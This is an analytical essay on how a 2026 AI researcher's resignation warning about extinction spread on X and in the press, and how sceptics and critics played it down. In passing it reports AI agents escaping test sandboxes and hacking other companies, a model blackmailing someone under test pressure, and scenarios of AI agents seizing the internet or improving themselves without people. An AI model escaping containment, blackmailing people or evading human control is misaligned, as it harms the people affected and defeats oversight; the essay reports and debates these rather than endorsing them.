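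On 10 September, Semafor reported that "top AI pioneers" had reaffirmed the extinction warning. One was Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei. But Chivers quoted Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People might survive that, though it is still an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. Yoshua Bengio said that month that one reason to believe the staff is that they see new models long before the public does.

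The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treated one researcher's warning as an event in itself, giving it an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press article (Veiga, 2026), he warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. This danger was closer and more specific than the one Coxon had described. In a CNN interview the next day, Amodei said he and Coxon agreed far more than they differed.

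Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. As paddo points out, Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei therefore amplified Coxon's warning but weakened the demand that went with it. paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh, since critics can hold a chief executive to his public call for the industry to slow down.

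### What dropped out

In the experiment with chains of conversations about triclosan, Moussaïd and colleagues found that messages got shorter as people retold them and that positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. Something similar happened when journalists reported on Coxon's thread. Coxon had made two clearly hopeful statements, that he was optimistic about coordination and that agreements between US laboratories had become more viable. Lichtenberg and Vennavally-Rao each wrote a full-length article about the thread, and neither article repeated either statement.

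The proposed remedy often disappeared too. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what we are supposed to do. The sixth post did propose a remedy, but only laboratories and governments could carry it out, so worried readers would still have had reason to ask what they themselves could do.

A week after the resignation, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) summarized the thread as saying that AI could end humanity within the decade and that the companies' leaders "are not doing anything about it". But Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was that people there understood the danger and had talked themselves into racing anyway.

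The experiment is only partly comparable, because its participants spoke from memory and heard only the previous person in the chain, so much of the loss was probably forgetting. On X, a repost is an exact copy, and people had reposted Coxon's opening post 164,000 times by mid-September. Anyone who doubted a headline could find the original in seconds. The losses in this case came mostly from writers choosing what to include, and an omission by a writer for a large outlet affects far more people than one by a participant in a chain of ten.

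### What the view counts cover

The largest figures for Coxon's warning are for his opening post alone. It had over 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios, and over 150 million on the afternoon of the 10th, according to Forlini. It reached 169 million by the 13th and was still there on the 15th. About two-thirds of the views came in little more than a day, and the post had almost stopped spreading by the time Amodei appeared on CNN.

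The opening post says that the companies are gambling with people's lives, but it does not mention extinction. The explicit claim comes in the third post, which had 24.1 million views in Zeteo's snapshot of 10 September, less than a sixth of the opening post's total. Axios and Forlini both gave the opening post's total and then quoted the third post, as if the same number of people had seen both.

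Hubinger's endorsement had 40.2 million views in the same snapshot, compared with 24.1 million for the Coxon post it quoted. X evidently does not count every view of a quoting post as a view of the quoted one, or Coxon's count would be at least as high as Hubinger's. More people may therefore have read Coxon's sentence about extinction in Hubinger's post than in Coxon's own thread. Even if nobody saw both posts, they reached at most about 64 million people, which is a huge audience but much smaller than the headline figure.

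View counts also do not show how many people read a post, since one person can view it several times or view it without reading it. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, nonetheless wrote that more than a hundred million people had read the post within a day.

Comparisons with earlier warnings need similar care because the view counts cover different periods. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post, which had been online for more than two years. Sharma's figure of about 1 million covers only the first 48 hours. Coxon's opening post passed 150 million views in less than two days, about 150 times as many as Sharma's over a similar period. It had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, and that ratio would probably be higher if we could compare their first two days.

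The July 2026 employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. It had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic co-founders, but has no comparable view count. Signatures measure support rather than attention, so they can't be converted into views. Still, Lichtenberg judges that none of the earlier resignations or statements had as much effect as Coxon's thread, although far more insiders supported the letter.

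### Why Coxon's warning spread

The earlier cases make it possible to test some of the explanations for Coxon's reach.

| Warning | Reported reach | Public backing from serving staff | Opposition to data centres | AI security incidents of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | Little | Hardly an issue | Not yet |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Little | Becoming a majority | Not yet |
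| Employees' letter, July 2026 | 1,171 signatures | The signatories themselves | Majority | Partly known |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 150 million views in under two days | From 83 minutes after the thread | Majority | Widely known |

paddo argues that the replies made the difference. After earlier resignations, colleagues inside the companies stayed silent, but this time they agreed. Their support probably did help. A serving employee can check a former colleague's claims and has a job to lose by confirming them, so readers had good reason to take the endorsements seriously.

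But over a thousand serving employees backed the letter, and it did not attract comparable attention. It is also unclear whether staff endorsements caused the thread to spread or followed its spread. No published count shows how many views the thread had before Hubinger endorsed it, and some staff may have spoken up because it was already widely shared. For example, the colleague who had worked at DeepMind posted about 16 hours after Coxon, so she could hardly have caused the early spread.

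Lichtenberg stresses the role of the audience. In February and March 2026, several polls found for the first time that a majority of Americans opposed data centres, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. Hinton in 2023 and Leike in 2024 had no such public anger to draw on. This could explain why Coxon's warning did better than theirs, but not why it did better than the letter, which reached the same hostile public two months earlier.

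Hostility to data centres also has little to do with extinction. Someone may oppose a data centre because of electricity prices and find talk of killer machines absurd. When Vennavally-Rao interviewed people on the street in Toronto, an art student said she already feared for her career, and a 21-year-old mentioned lost jobs and AI systems that had broken out of tests. None of the people he quoted brought up data centres. This was a small sample from one city, but the answers suggest that a more general unease about AI mattered at least as much as opposition to data centres.

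The summer's security incidents fit the timing better. In a chronology published on the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were active online in large numbers in June and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outside investigators showed in August that the events were much worse than it had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigners with an interest in a dramatic story, but this sequence would explain why audiences were more willing to believe Coxon in September than in July.

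Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the OpenAI incident and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics made the public readier to listen over the year. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate this change, because he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and so is not an ally of Coxon's.

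The incidents are the best supported of these explanations, but only because they help distinguish September from July. The letter, unlike the thread, also did not mention extinction, accuse a company or tell a personal story. A young man who gives up his shares and quits is easier to put on television than a list of 1,171 names. With only one letter and one thread to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the incidents and how much from the story.

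Luck must have played some part. Lambert notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of dangerous AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert also thinks that nobody, including Coxon, knew the thread would spread so far. Early reposts from a handful of large accounts can determine whether X shows a post to thousands of people or millions. Chance may explain why this particular warning spread, even if the mood of September 2026 made it likely that some warning would.

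### Following the crowd

In an information cascade, people follow the visible choices of those before them and set aside their own information. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model in 1992. It shows how sensible people can end up agreeing on something false.

Suppose people decide one after another whether a danger is serious. Each has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

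The first person follows their own clue. If the second person's clue agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so they toss a coin.

If the first two people both choose "serious" and the third person's clue points the other way, that clue cancels out the first person's. The second person's choice still counts slightly in favour of "serious", because it may have come from their clue rather than the coin. The third person therefore chooses "serious" whatever their own clue, and so does everybody after them. This is a cascade, and nobody can infer these people's clues from their choices.

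If the danger really is serious, the first two people can both get it right in two ways. Either both clues are right, or the first is right, the second is wrong and the coin happens to favour the right answer:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595

In the same way, the chance that they both get it wrong is:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, the first two people choose differently, their clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh. This can happen repeatedly, but a cascade has begun by the sixth person more than 99 per cent of the time. About 75 per cent of cascades end on the right answer (0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195)) and about 25 per cent end on the wrong one.

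A person with only their own clue would be right 70 per cent of the time. A crowd of a million would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because it did not use the information its members had. If eleven people revealed their clues and went with the majority, they would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

Cascades are also fragile because they are based on so little information. A convincing piece of public evidence can reverse one, even after a million people have made the same choice.

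The model describes the people who shared Coxon's thread fairly well if they knew little about AI and reacted to the huge numbers beside it. But it leaves out a lot, including that people on X could read Coxon's reasons as well as see that others had shared them, and that they could repost the thread without believing it, for instance to mock it.

### When the crowd knows something

The laboratory staff only partly fit the model because they had their own knowledge. Hubinger works on alignment every day and could judge whether Anthropic had a plan without relying on a view count. His endorsement of Coxon revealed his private information, whereas people in an information cascade ignore theirs.

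The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", and paddo agrees. In a preference cascade, people keep an opinion to themselves until enough others have voiced it. Coxon claims that senior people fear extinction in private but choose milder words in public, which would be the situation before such a cascade. More than a thousand employees had already signed their names to a worry about control in July, so they had mainly held back from talking about everyone dying.

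The staff's agreement is nevertheless weaker evidence than it looks, because they study similar AI models, read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their judgements are not independent. Suppose nine people each have a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, as in the model, and all nine agree. If their clues are independent and the odds were even at the start, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1. If all nine rely on a single shared clue, the odds are only 7 to 3. The real case lies between these extremes. Interconnects suggests it is towards the lower end, since Lambert finds that people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

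The model also assumes that everyone chooses in public. On X, employees who disagreed with Coxon could say nothing, and those who thought their employer was behaving well may have seen little point in joining an argument about extinction. Zeteo's list of nine shows concern in several laboratories, but the number of people who spoke up is very weak evidence of how many of their colleagues share it.

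### Repetition and belief

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and repetition makes it come to mind more easily. Those who find the claim plausible then repeat it to others. Kuran and Sunstein also thought people repeat a claim to win approval or avoid criticism.

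The figure of 10 per cent spread in a way that could produce this effect. Hubinger gave it as a personal estimate. The BBC then asked Hinton about it, and he declined to call it unreasonable. Canada's CTV News put it to Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University, who rejected it as "thrown out for effect", though his doubts also made it more familiar. Someone who followed the news that week would have heard the number from several experts, even though they did not all endorse it.

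Nobody has measured whether repetition made people believe Coxon. Lichtenberg rightly adds that an availability cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The 169 million views are therefore no reason to trust Coxon more or less than Sharma.

### Organised amplification

Some repetition of warnings is deliberate. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced public campaigns when it hired John Sherman as director of public engagement. The plans included "emotionally resonant" video advertisements, new podcasts and "strategic influencer collaborations".

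Other groups recruit people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) described a Frame Fellowship gathering in Berkeley, California, where content creators who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips received advice on how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

Such creators can reach people who would never read an open letter, and being paid or trained does not make them insincere. But they look independent, so someone who hears the same warning from a book reviewer, a climate activist and a gadget expert may reasonably take it for three separate judgements. If one group recruited and briefed all three, the warning is closer to a single judgement. Viewers can take this into account only if creators disclose who paid for each video or helped to make it.

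Several critics think Coxon's resignation was itself part of a campaign. Most of them point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members and funders prioritise preventing extinction by AI. In the *Stanford Review* article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by political action committees, philanthropic organisations, research non-profits and advocacy groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

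Goertzel, who has long worked on building human-level AI, makes a more personal case. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, according to a research group's reading of a foundation's filings. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, effective altruism's largest funders. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip".

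Even if the figure is correct, a scholarship four years earlier was not payment for the thread. It does make it less likely that what Coxon saw at work first alarmed him, which some readers may have assumed. He does not say in the thread when his fears began, and his colleagues could confirm or deny what he reports about their beliefs, whatever his background. Moskovitz, the source of the money, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which complicates any simple story about a campaign against the companies.

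*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a post from the online magazine Pirate Wires that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic, cites unnamed sources who say that the public relations firm DEY. booked Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source said it had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation.

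Coxon had arranged the *Wall Street Journal* exclusive in advance, and three accounts that cover AI policy quoted the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, which anyone with a message might arrange when leaving a job. Lambert calls it "opportunistic media coordination" and suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to share the thread. He does not think it was a mass political campaign.

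Lambert's reading fits the numbers best. A prepared newspaper story and friendly accounts can get a thread noticed in its first hour, and a good publicist can get its author on television. But safety groups had used similar methods to support earlier warnings, none of which came close to 150 million views. The thread already had more than 115 million views on the day of Coxon's CNN interview, so the television appearances explain little of its reach on X.

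Whether Coxon had help still affects how much people should trust him. He presented himself as someone with nothing left to gain, and he had given up his shares to prove it. Hiring a publicist would not contradict that. But if Pirate Wires is right about both the bookings and the denial, he misled people about who was helping him, and they would have reason to wonder what else he had left out.

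## How experts play warnings down

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon posted his thread, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Cal Newport both told readers not to believe its most frightening claim. In the social amplification framework, both men were stations, like the reporters who spread the thread, but they attenuated its message. Experts can weaken a warning by disputing it, drawing attention to other harms or discrediting whoever gave it. People also weaken their own warnings when they use milder words in public than in private.

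None of this is improper in itself. If a warning exaggerates the danger, a sceptic who plays it down leaves the public better informed.

### "Zero concerns"

Yann LeCun, the neural-network pioneer who had put the risk from AI below 0.01 per cent, still wasn't worried "at all" in 2026 about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did exactly what people had asked them to do. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

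Melanie Mitchell had given much the same explanation. An OpenAI safety researcher whom Forlini cites also thinks that AI laboratories understand too little about cybersecurity, and considers this one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun agrees with the researcher about this fault but not about how much to fear from it. Other security experts take a middle position. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they argue the incidents so far call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

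Marcus disputes less than LeCun does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells viewers of Coxon's CNN interview that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. But he accepts that AI poses many real risks and thinks Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon knows from what he is guessing.

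### Physical limits and checkpoints

LeCun's remarks about sandboxes concern one kind of incident. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued more generally, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to kill everyone, even if someone builds one.

They argue that AI does not at present threaten us in any of the ways one species drives another extinct, which are competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and altering the climate or habitat it depends on. People supply AI systems with energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the supply chains between them. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software,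 and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. They would have a similar chance with weapons, since a government would first have to put an AI system in control of them.

They also deny that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

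The example does show that intelligence does not decide such events, but it also supports the other side of the argument. The plants had no hostile intentions and did their damage as a side effect, which is how Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people.

The argument about checkpoints depends on whether anyone would stop at one. Automating a mine or a port is profitable, and each step may look harmless to the company that takes it. A system that still needs people could also cooperate until it no longer needs them. Richards and colleagues consider that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building what it needs, and they recommend AI literacy and better tools against deception, by analogy with training against phishing emails. That advice is sensible for present-day fraud, but it is hard to see why it would work against something far more intelligent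 than its victims.

Richards and colleagues argue that extinction should not be a global priority, though they do not claim it is impossible. They compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. On this reasoning, an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even the remotest chance of extinction outweighs every ordinary problem and no further argument is possible.

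People who worry about extinction do not need to assume an infinite loss, however. With eight billion lives at stake, LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent gives 800,000 expected deaths. A probability of 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would give 400 million if it referred to extinction alone. The comparison with Pascal works against someone who demands action despite thinking the probability is minute, but not against someone who thinks it is 5 per cent. The real disagreement is about how high the probability is.

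Arguments like these have mostly appeared in magazines and newspapers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, note that scepticism has received little rigorous treatment in academic journals. They reconstruct and assess three common arguments, including the argument that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene.

### Normal technology

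In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies can transform society, but object to utopian and dystopian writers who treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

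Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essays that no threshold of AI capability will lead to sudden impacts, and that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right about thresholds, people will probably have time to notice and correct mistakes.

In a May 2026 essay, also on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, they set out the drawbacks of "extraordinary" government action against AI, such as restrictions on what companies can release, and recommended resilience instead. They repeated the idea after Coxon's resignation. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, but argued that alignment alone cannot make AI safe. They called for sandboxes and human oversight in case alignment fails, for organisations to use their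 own AI systems to defend against AI attacks, and for plans to restore essential services afterwards.

This advice is practical, but it shifts the discussion from extinction to disasters that people can recover from if they have prepared, such as an attack on a city's water supply. Their proposals therefore answer Hubinger only if the danger comes as a series of disasters that people survive, which they expect and he doubts.

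Much of the argument now depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this would cause an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that doing so would take many more technical innovations. He thinks laboratories avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out the answer, and calls that claim a "rhetorical crutch" from the 1960s. The idea's age is not evidence against it, though. Good had no AI system that could write software, whereas Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code.

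Narayanan gave a more detailed argument in late September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research and development work Claude leads. He thinks people were reading too much into the chart, because AI can take over tasks without automating a whole process, a company can automate a process without progressing faster, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion. He points to software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and in his judgement they deliver software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, which would also give them regular chances to check the AI's work.

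Narayanan made one important exception, writing that human control could break down if companies created a closed loop in which AI improved itself without people. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computation used in training. He doubts that even this loop would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. LeCun has not changed his position at all. Narayanan has not clearly changed his either, but he now wants governments to watch the loop that Coxon accused the companies of racing towards.

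Later evidence somewhat weakens the second of Narayanan's distinctions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. Salvaggio is unconvinced because Anthropic commissioned the report, METR stressed its uncertainty, and Anthropic blacked out the evidence that METR had found most useful. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but the estimate suggests that automation has already sped up progress, at least on benchmarks, though this is not the same as a closed loop.

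### Harms that already exist

Some experts spend little time on whether AI could cause extinction and argue that talking about it does damage. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and others say it draws attention away from people AI already harms. Lennard (2026) made the same complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published six days after Coxon's resignation, and named data centres and AI weapons as the neglected subjects.

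The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that companies might welcome talk of extinction because it distracts from AI's current harms. He listed errors, discrimination, surveillance by governments and firms, job losses and heavy energy use. Reducing these harms, he argued, costs money and annoys shareholders. He expected action against extinction to be far cheaper, consisting of vague papers, workshops and donations to university laboratories. His reply to people who ask why society can't deal with both was that money and attention are finite.

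In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk up future dangers to make present ones look small. Kayser-Bril heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He contrasts this strategy with that of cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries later copied them. He notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of a catastrophe.

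His evidence is that officials changed what they talked about. He writes that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the 22-word statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules US companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

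That sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the companies planned it or that the warning caused the retreat. Galanos had already traced the fear of existential risk in European, British and American policy documents from 2014 to 2018, so the subject was not entirely new to governments. Kayser-Bril also says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. He treats the pause letter of March 2023 as part of the industry's strategy, although few people at the leading laboratories signed it. The tobacco industry is known to have made its decision at a meeting, but Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret meeting of AI executives less likely than that each of them saw the power of the story.

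Laws to prevent human extinction from AI can conflict with laws to reduce its present harms. Richards and colleagues point out that a ban on releasing a model for anyone to download might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Other measures help with both, such as keeping AI systems out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms is a separate question that researchers can test.

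### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

Calo also suspected that "doomsaying is great marketing", because people would assume that a technology that could end the world is worth having. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that adopts and spreads the inflated claims of a technology's makers. He had in mind outside critics, such as an author who warns that an app can control people's minds. Such an author repeats what the app's makers tell advertisers, but with horror instead of delight.

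Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word differently, for companies that criticise themselves to make their products look powerful. This implies a tactic, whereas Vinsel's version does not imply that anyone is lying, because a critic can sincerely repeat a company's exaggerations. Jones also blames journalists for repeating round numbers like 10 and 20 per cent after Coxon's resignation and seldom asking for evidence.

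Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the most careful version of the marketing argument. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real, but argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". AI is extremely expensive, and the companies do not yet have a proven way to make the money back. To justify their valuations, they need investors and customers to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history. Serazio argues that warnings support this belief, because a technology that can destroy civilisation can surely also handle everyday tasks such as email.

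Salvaggio reports that Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but it is not obvious that fear raises a share price. LeCun, who strongly dislikes the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and thinks they are bad for the whole industry. Frightened voters may demand laws that cost the companies money, and frightened customers may stay away. Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Companies that advertise this way presumably don't expect talk of extinction to attract ordinary customers, though it might still impress investors.

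Several employees answered the charge in September 2026. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply frightened. Zeteo asked whether they would really do so once Anthropic's share sale had made them rich. The question is fair to ask of Thomas, because nobody could take up his offer, but it does not apply to Coxon, who had given up his shares.

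LeCun unintentionally provided some further evidence that the warnings are sincere. He said that believers in effective altruism at AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and that people were apparently having "mental issues". Forlini adds that, according to the *Financial Times*, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared that their work could do serious harm. Their distress makes it less likely that the warnings are a marketing plot, though it does not make the fear reasonable.

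Serazio, however, is talking about the effects of warnings, as Baert would, so showing that a warning is sincere does not answer him. An honest warning can still help to sell shares. Earlier warnings from people with nothing to sell do not answer him either, but they do matter to Jones's argument. In 2002, when no company was selling anything that resembled ChatGPT, Bostrom included AI in his ranking of ways the world could end.

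Even proof that someone gains from warning about AI would not settle whether the warning is true. An estate agent has a reason to say that a house is dry, but it may still be dry, so a buyer should check the walls rather than assume they are damp. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly conclude in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

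### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Jones also suspects the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes laws for its own benefit. If a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenues of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenues of $20 million could not afford it. An established company might therefore welcome the law despite the expense, and a warning of extinction would give it a respectable reason to ask for one.

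The charge is plausible for rules with a high fixed cost, such as licences and compulsory audits, but much less so for a limit on the size of training runs. MIRI's proposed agreement would end the main business of the largest companies and hardly affect a small firm that adapts existing models. Coxon's suggested temporary ban would also hurt the leaders most, although a company that was ahead when the ban began might welcome it as a way to keep its lead.

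Companies do not always want more regulation either. Calo noted that Sam Altman, who signed the 22-word statement, warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the EU's rules became too burdensome. That looks more like an ordinary wish for light rules than a plan to burden rivals with regulation, and a general statement about extinction does not threaten that wish. Testing a suspicion of regulatory capture requires looking at the particular law a company supports and working out who would pay for it.

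### Technopanic

Another way to discredit people who give warnings is to present them as the latest in a long line of people who were wrong. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, helped popularise the word "technopanic" for an intense public and political reaction that is out of proportion to the harm from a new technology. Comics, video games and the early internet all provoked one.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, applies the idea to AI and asks who produces the panic. Commercial incentives are part of her answer. Her Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, cites a *Guardian* journalist whose article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. In an analysis of British coverage from early 2023, only 13 per cent of headlines concerned positive uses of AI.

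Weiss-Blatt also argues that two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, turned extinction by AI into a serious public topic. She names three main funders: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

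Those questions are worth asking, because the answers would sometimes change how an audience hears a speaker. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticises a documentary that places the campaigner Tristan Harris between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. The documentary does not mention that Harris's organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk.

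Weiss-Blatt is also convincing when she checks facts. In the film, an interviewee says that one of Anthropic's models learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before it did so. Knowing this gives viewers a good reason to be less alarmed.

Elsewhere in the same review, she attacks Yudkowsky rather than his argument. She introduces him only as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic" to show that he does not belong in a film with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He did write one, but he also founded a research institute on the dangers of AI, and we can't judge whether his argument is sound from either fact.

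Weiss-Blatt's most serious charge is that talk of certain extinction can lead to violence. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alert about a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. According to Stop AI, he had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's funds, and had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told the police and the major AI companies. He had said that nobody needed to care about a criminal record if everyone was going to die soon.

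The case gives speakers a reason to consider how their words might affect a desperate listener. But it is one case, and millions of people have heard the same warnings without threatening anyone. It also does not fit the account of a movement funded by billionaires, since Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI as a poor group of volunteers.

The history of technopanics is weaker evidence than it first appears. People remember the fear of comics because it now seems silly, but they don't call the early warnings about asbestos or leaded petrol panics, because those turned out to be right. To learn how often alarm about a new technology is mistaken, someone would have to collect all the alarms of a period, including those that people heeded in time, rather than just the famous mistakes.

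### Interests on the other side

If interests count against people who give warnings, they count against critics too. LeCun runs a new AI company, AMI Labs, and would presumably find it easier to raise money and hire staff if the public were less afraid of AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article on checkpoints, is a vice-president at Google. Nick Clegg, whom Swoboda and colleagues name among the critics of the existential risk argument, was for years one of the most senior executives at Meta. Jones wrote for Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI that asks readers for donations and invites them to join a march. Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*.

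None of these interests shows that the experts' arguments are wrong. Richards and colleagues gave reasons that anyone can examine, and the fact that one of them works at Google does not affect whether their claims about the chip supply chain are true.

Personal attacks became common in the autumn of 2026. Marcus disagrees with Coxon's forecast but defended him against false statements about how long he had worked at Anthropic. He also objected to people describing Coxon as an entry-level employee and claiming that he was a Democratic Party operative, a claim for which Marcus saw no real evidence. Sceptics were attacked too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, invited Scott Alexander to answer his arguments. Alexander (2026) did so in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, but first told him that his public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable".

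### Milder words

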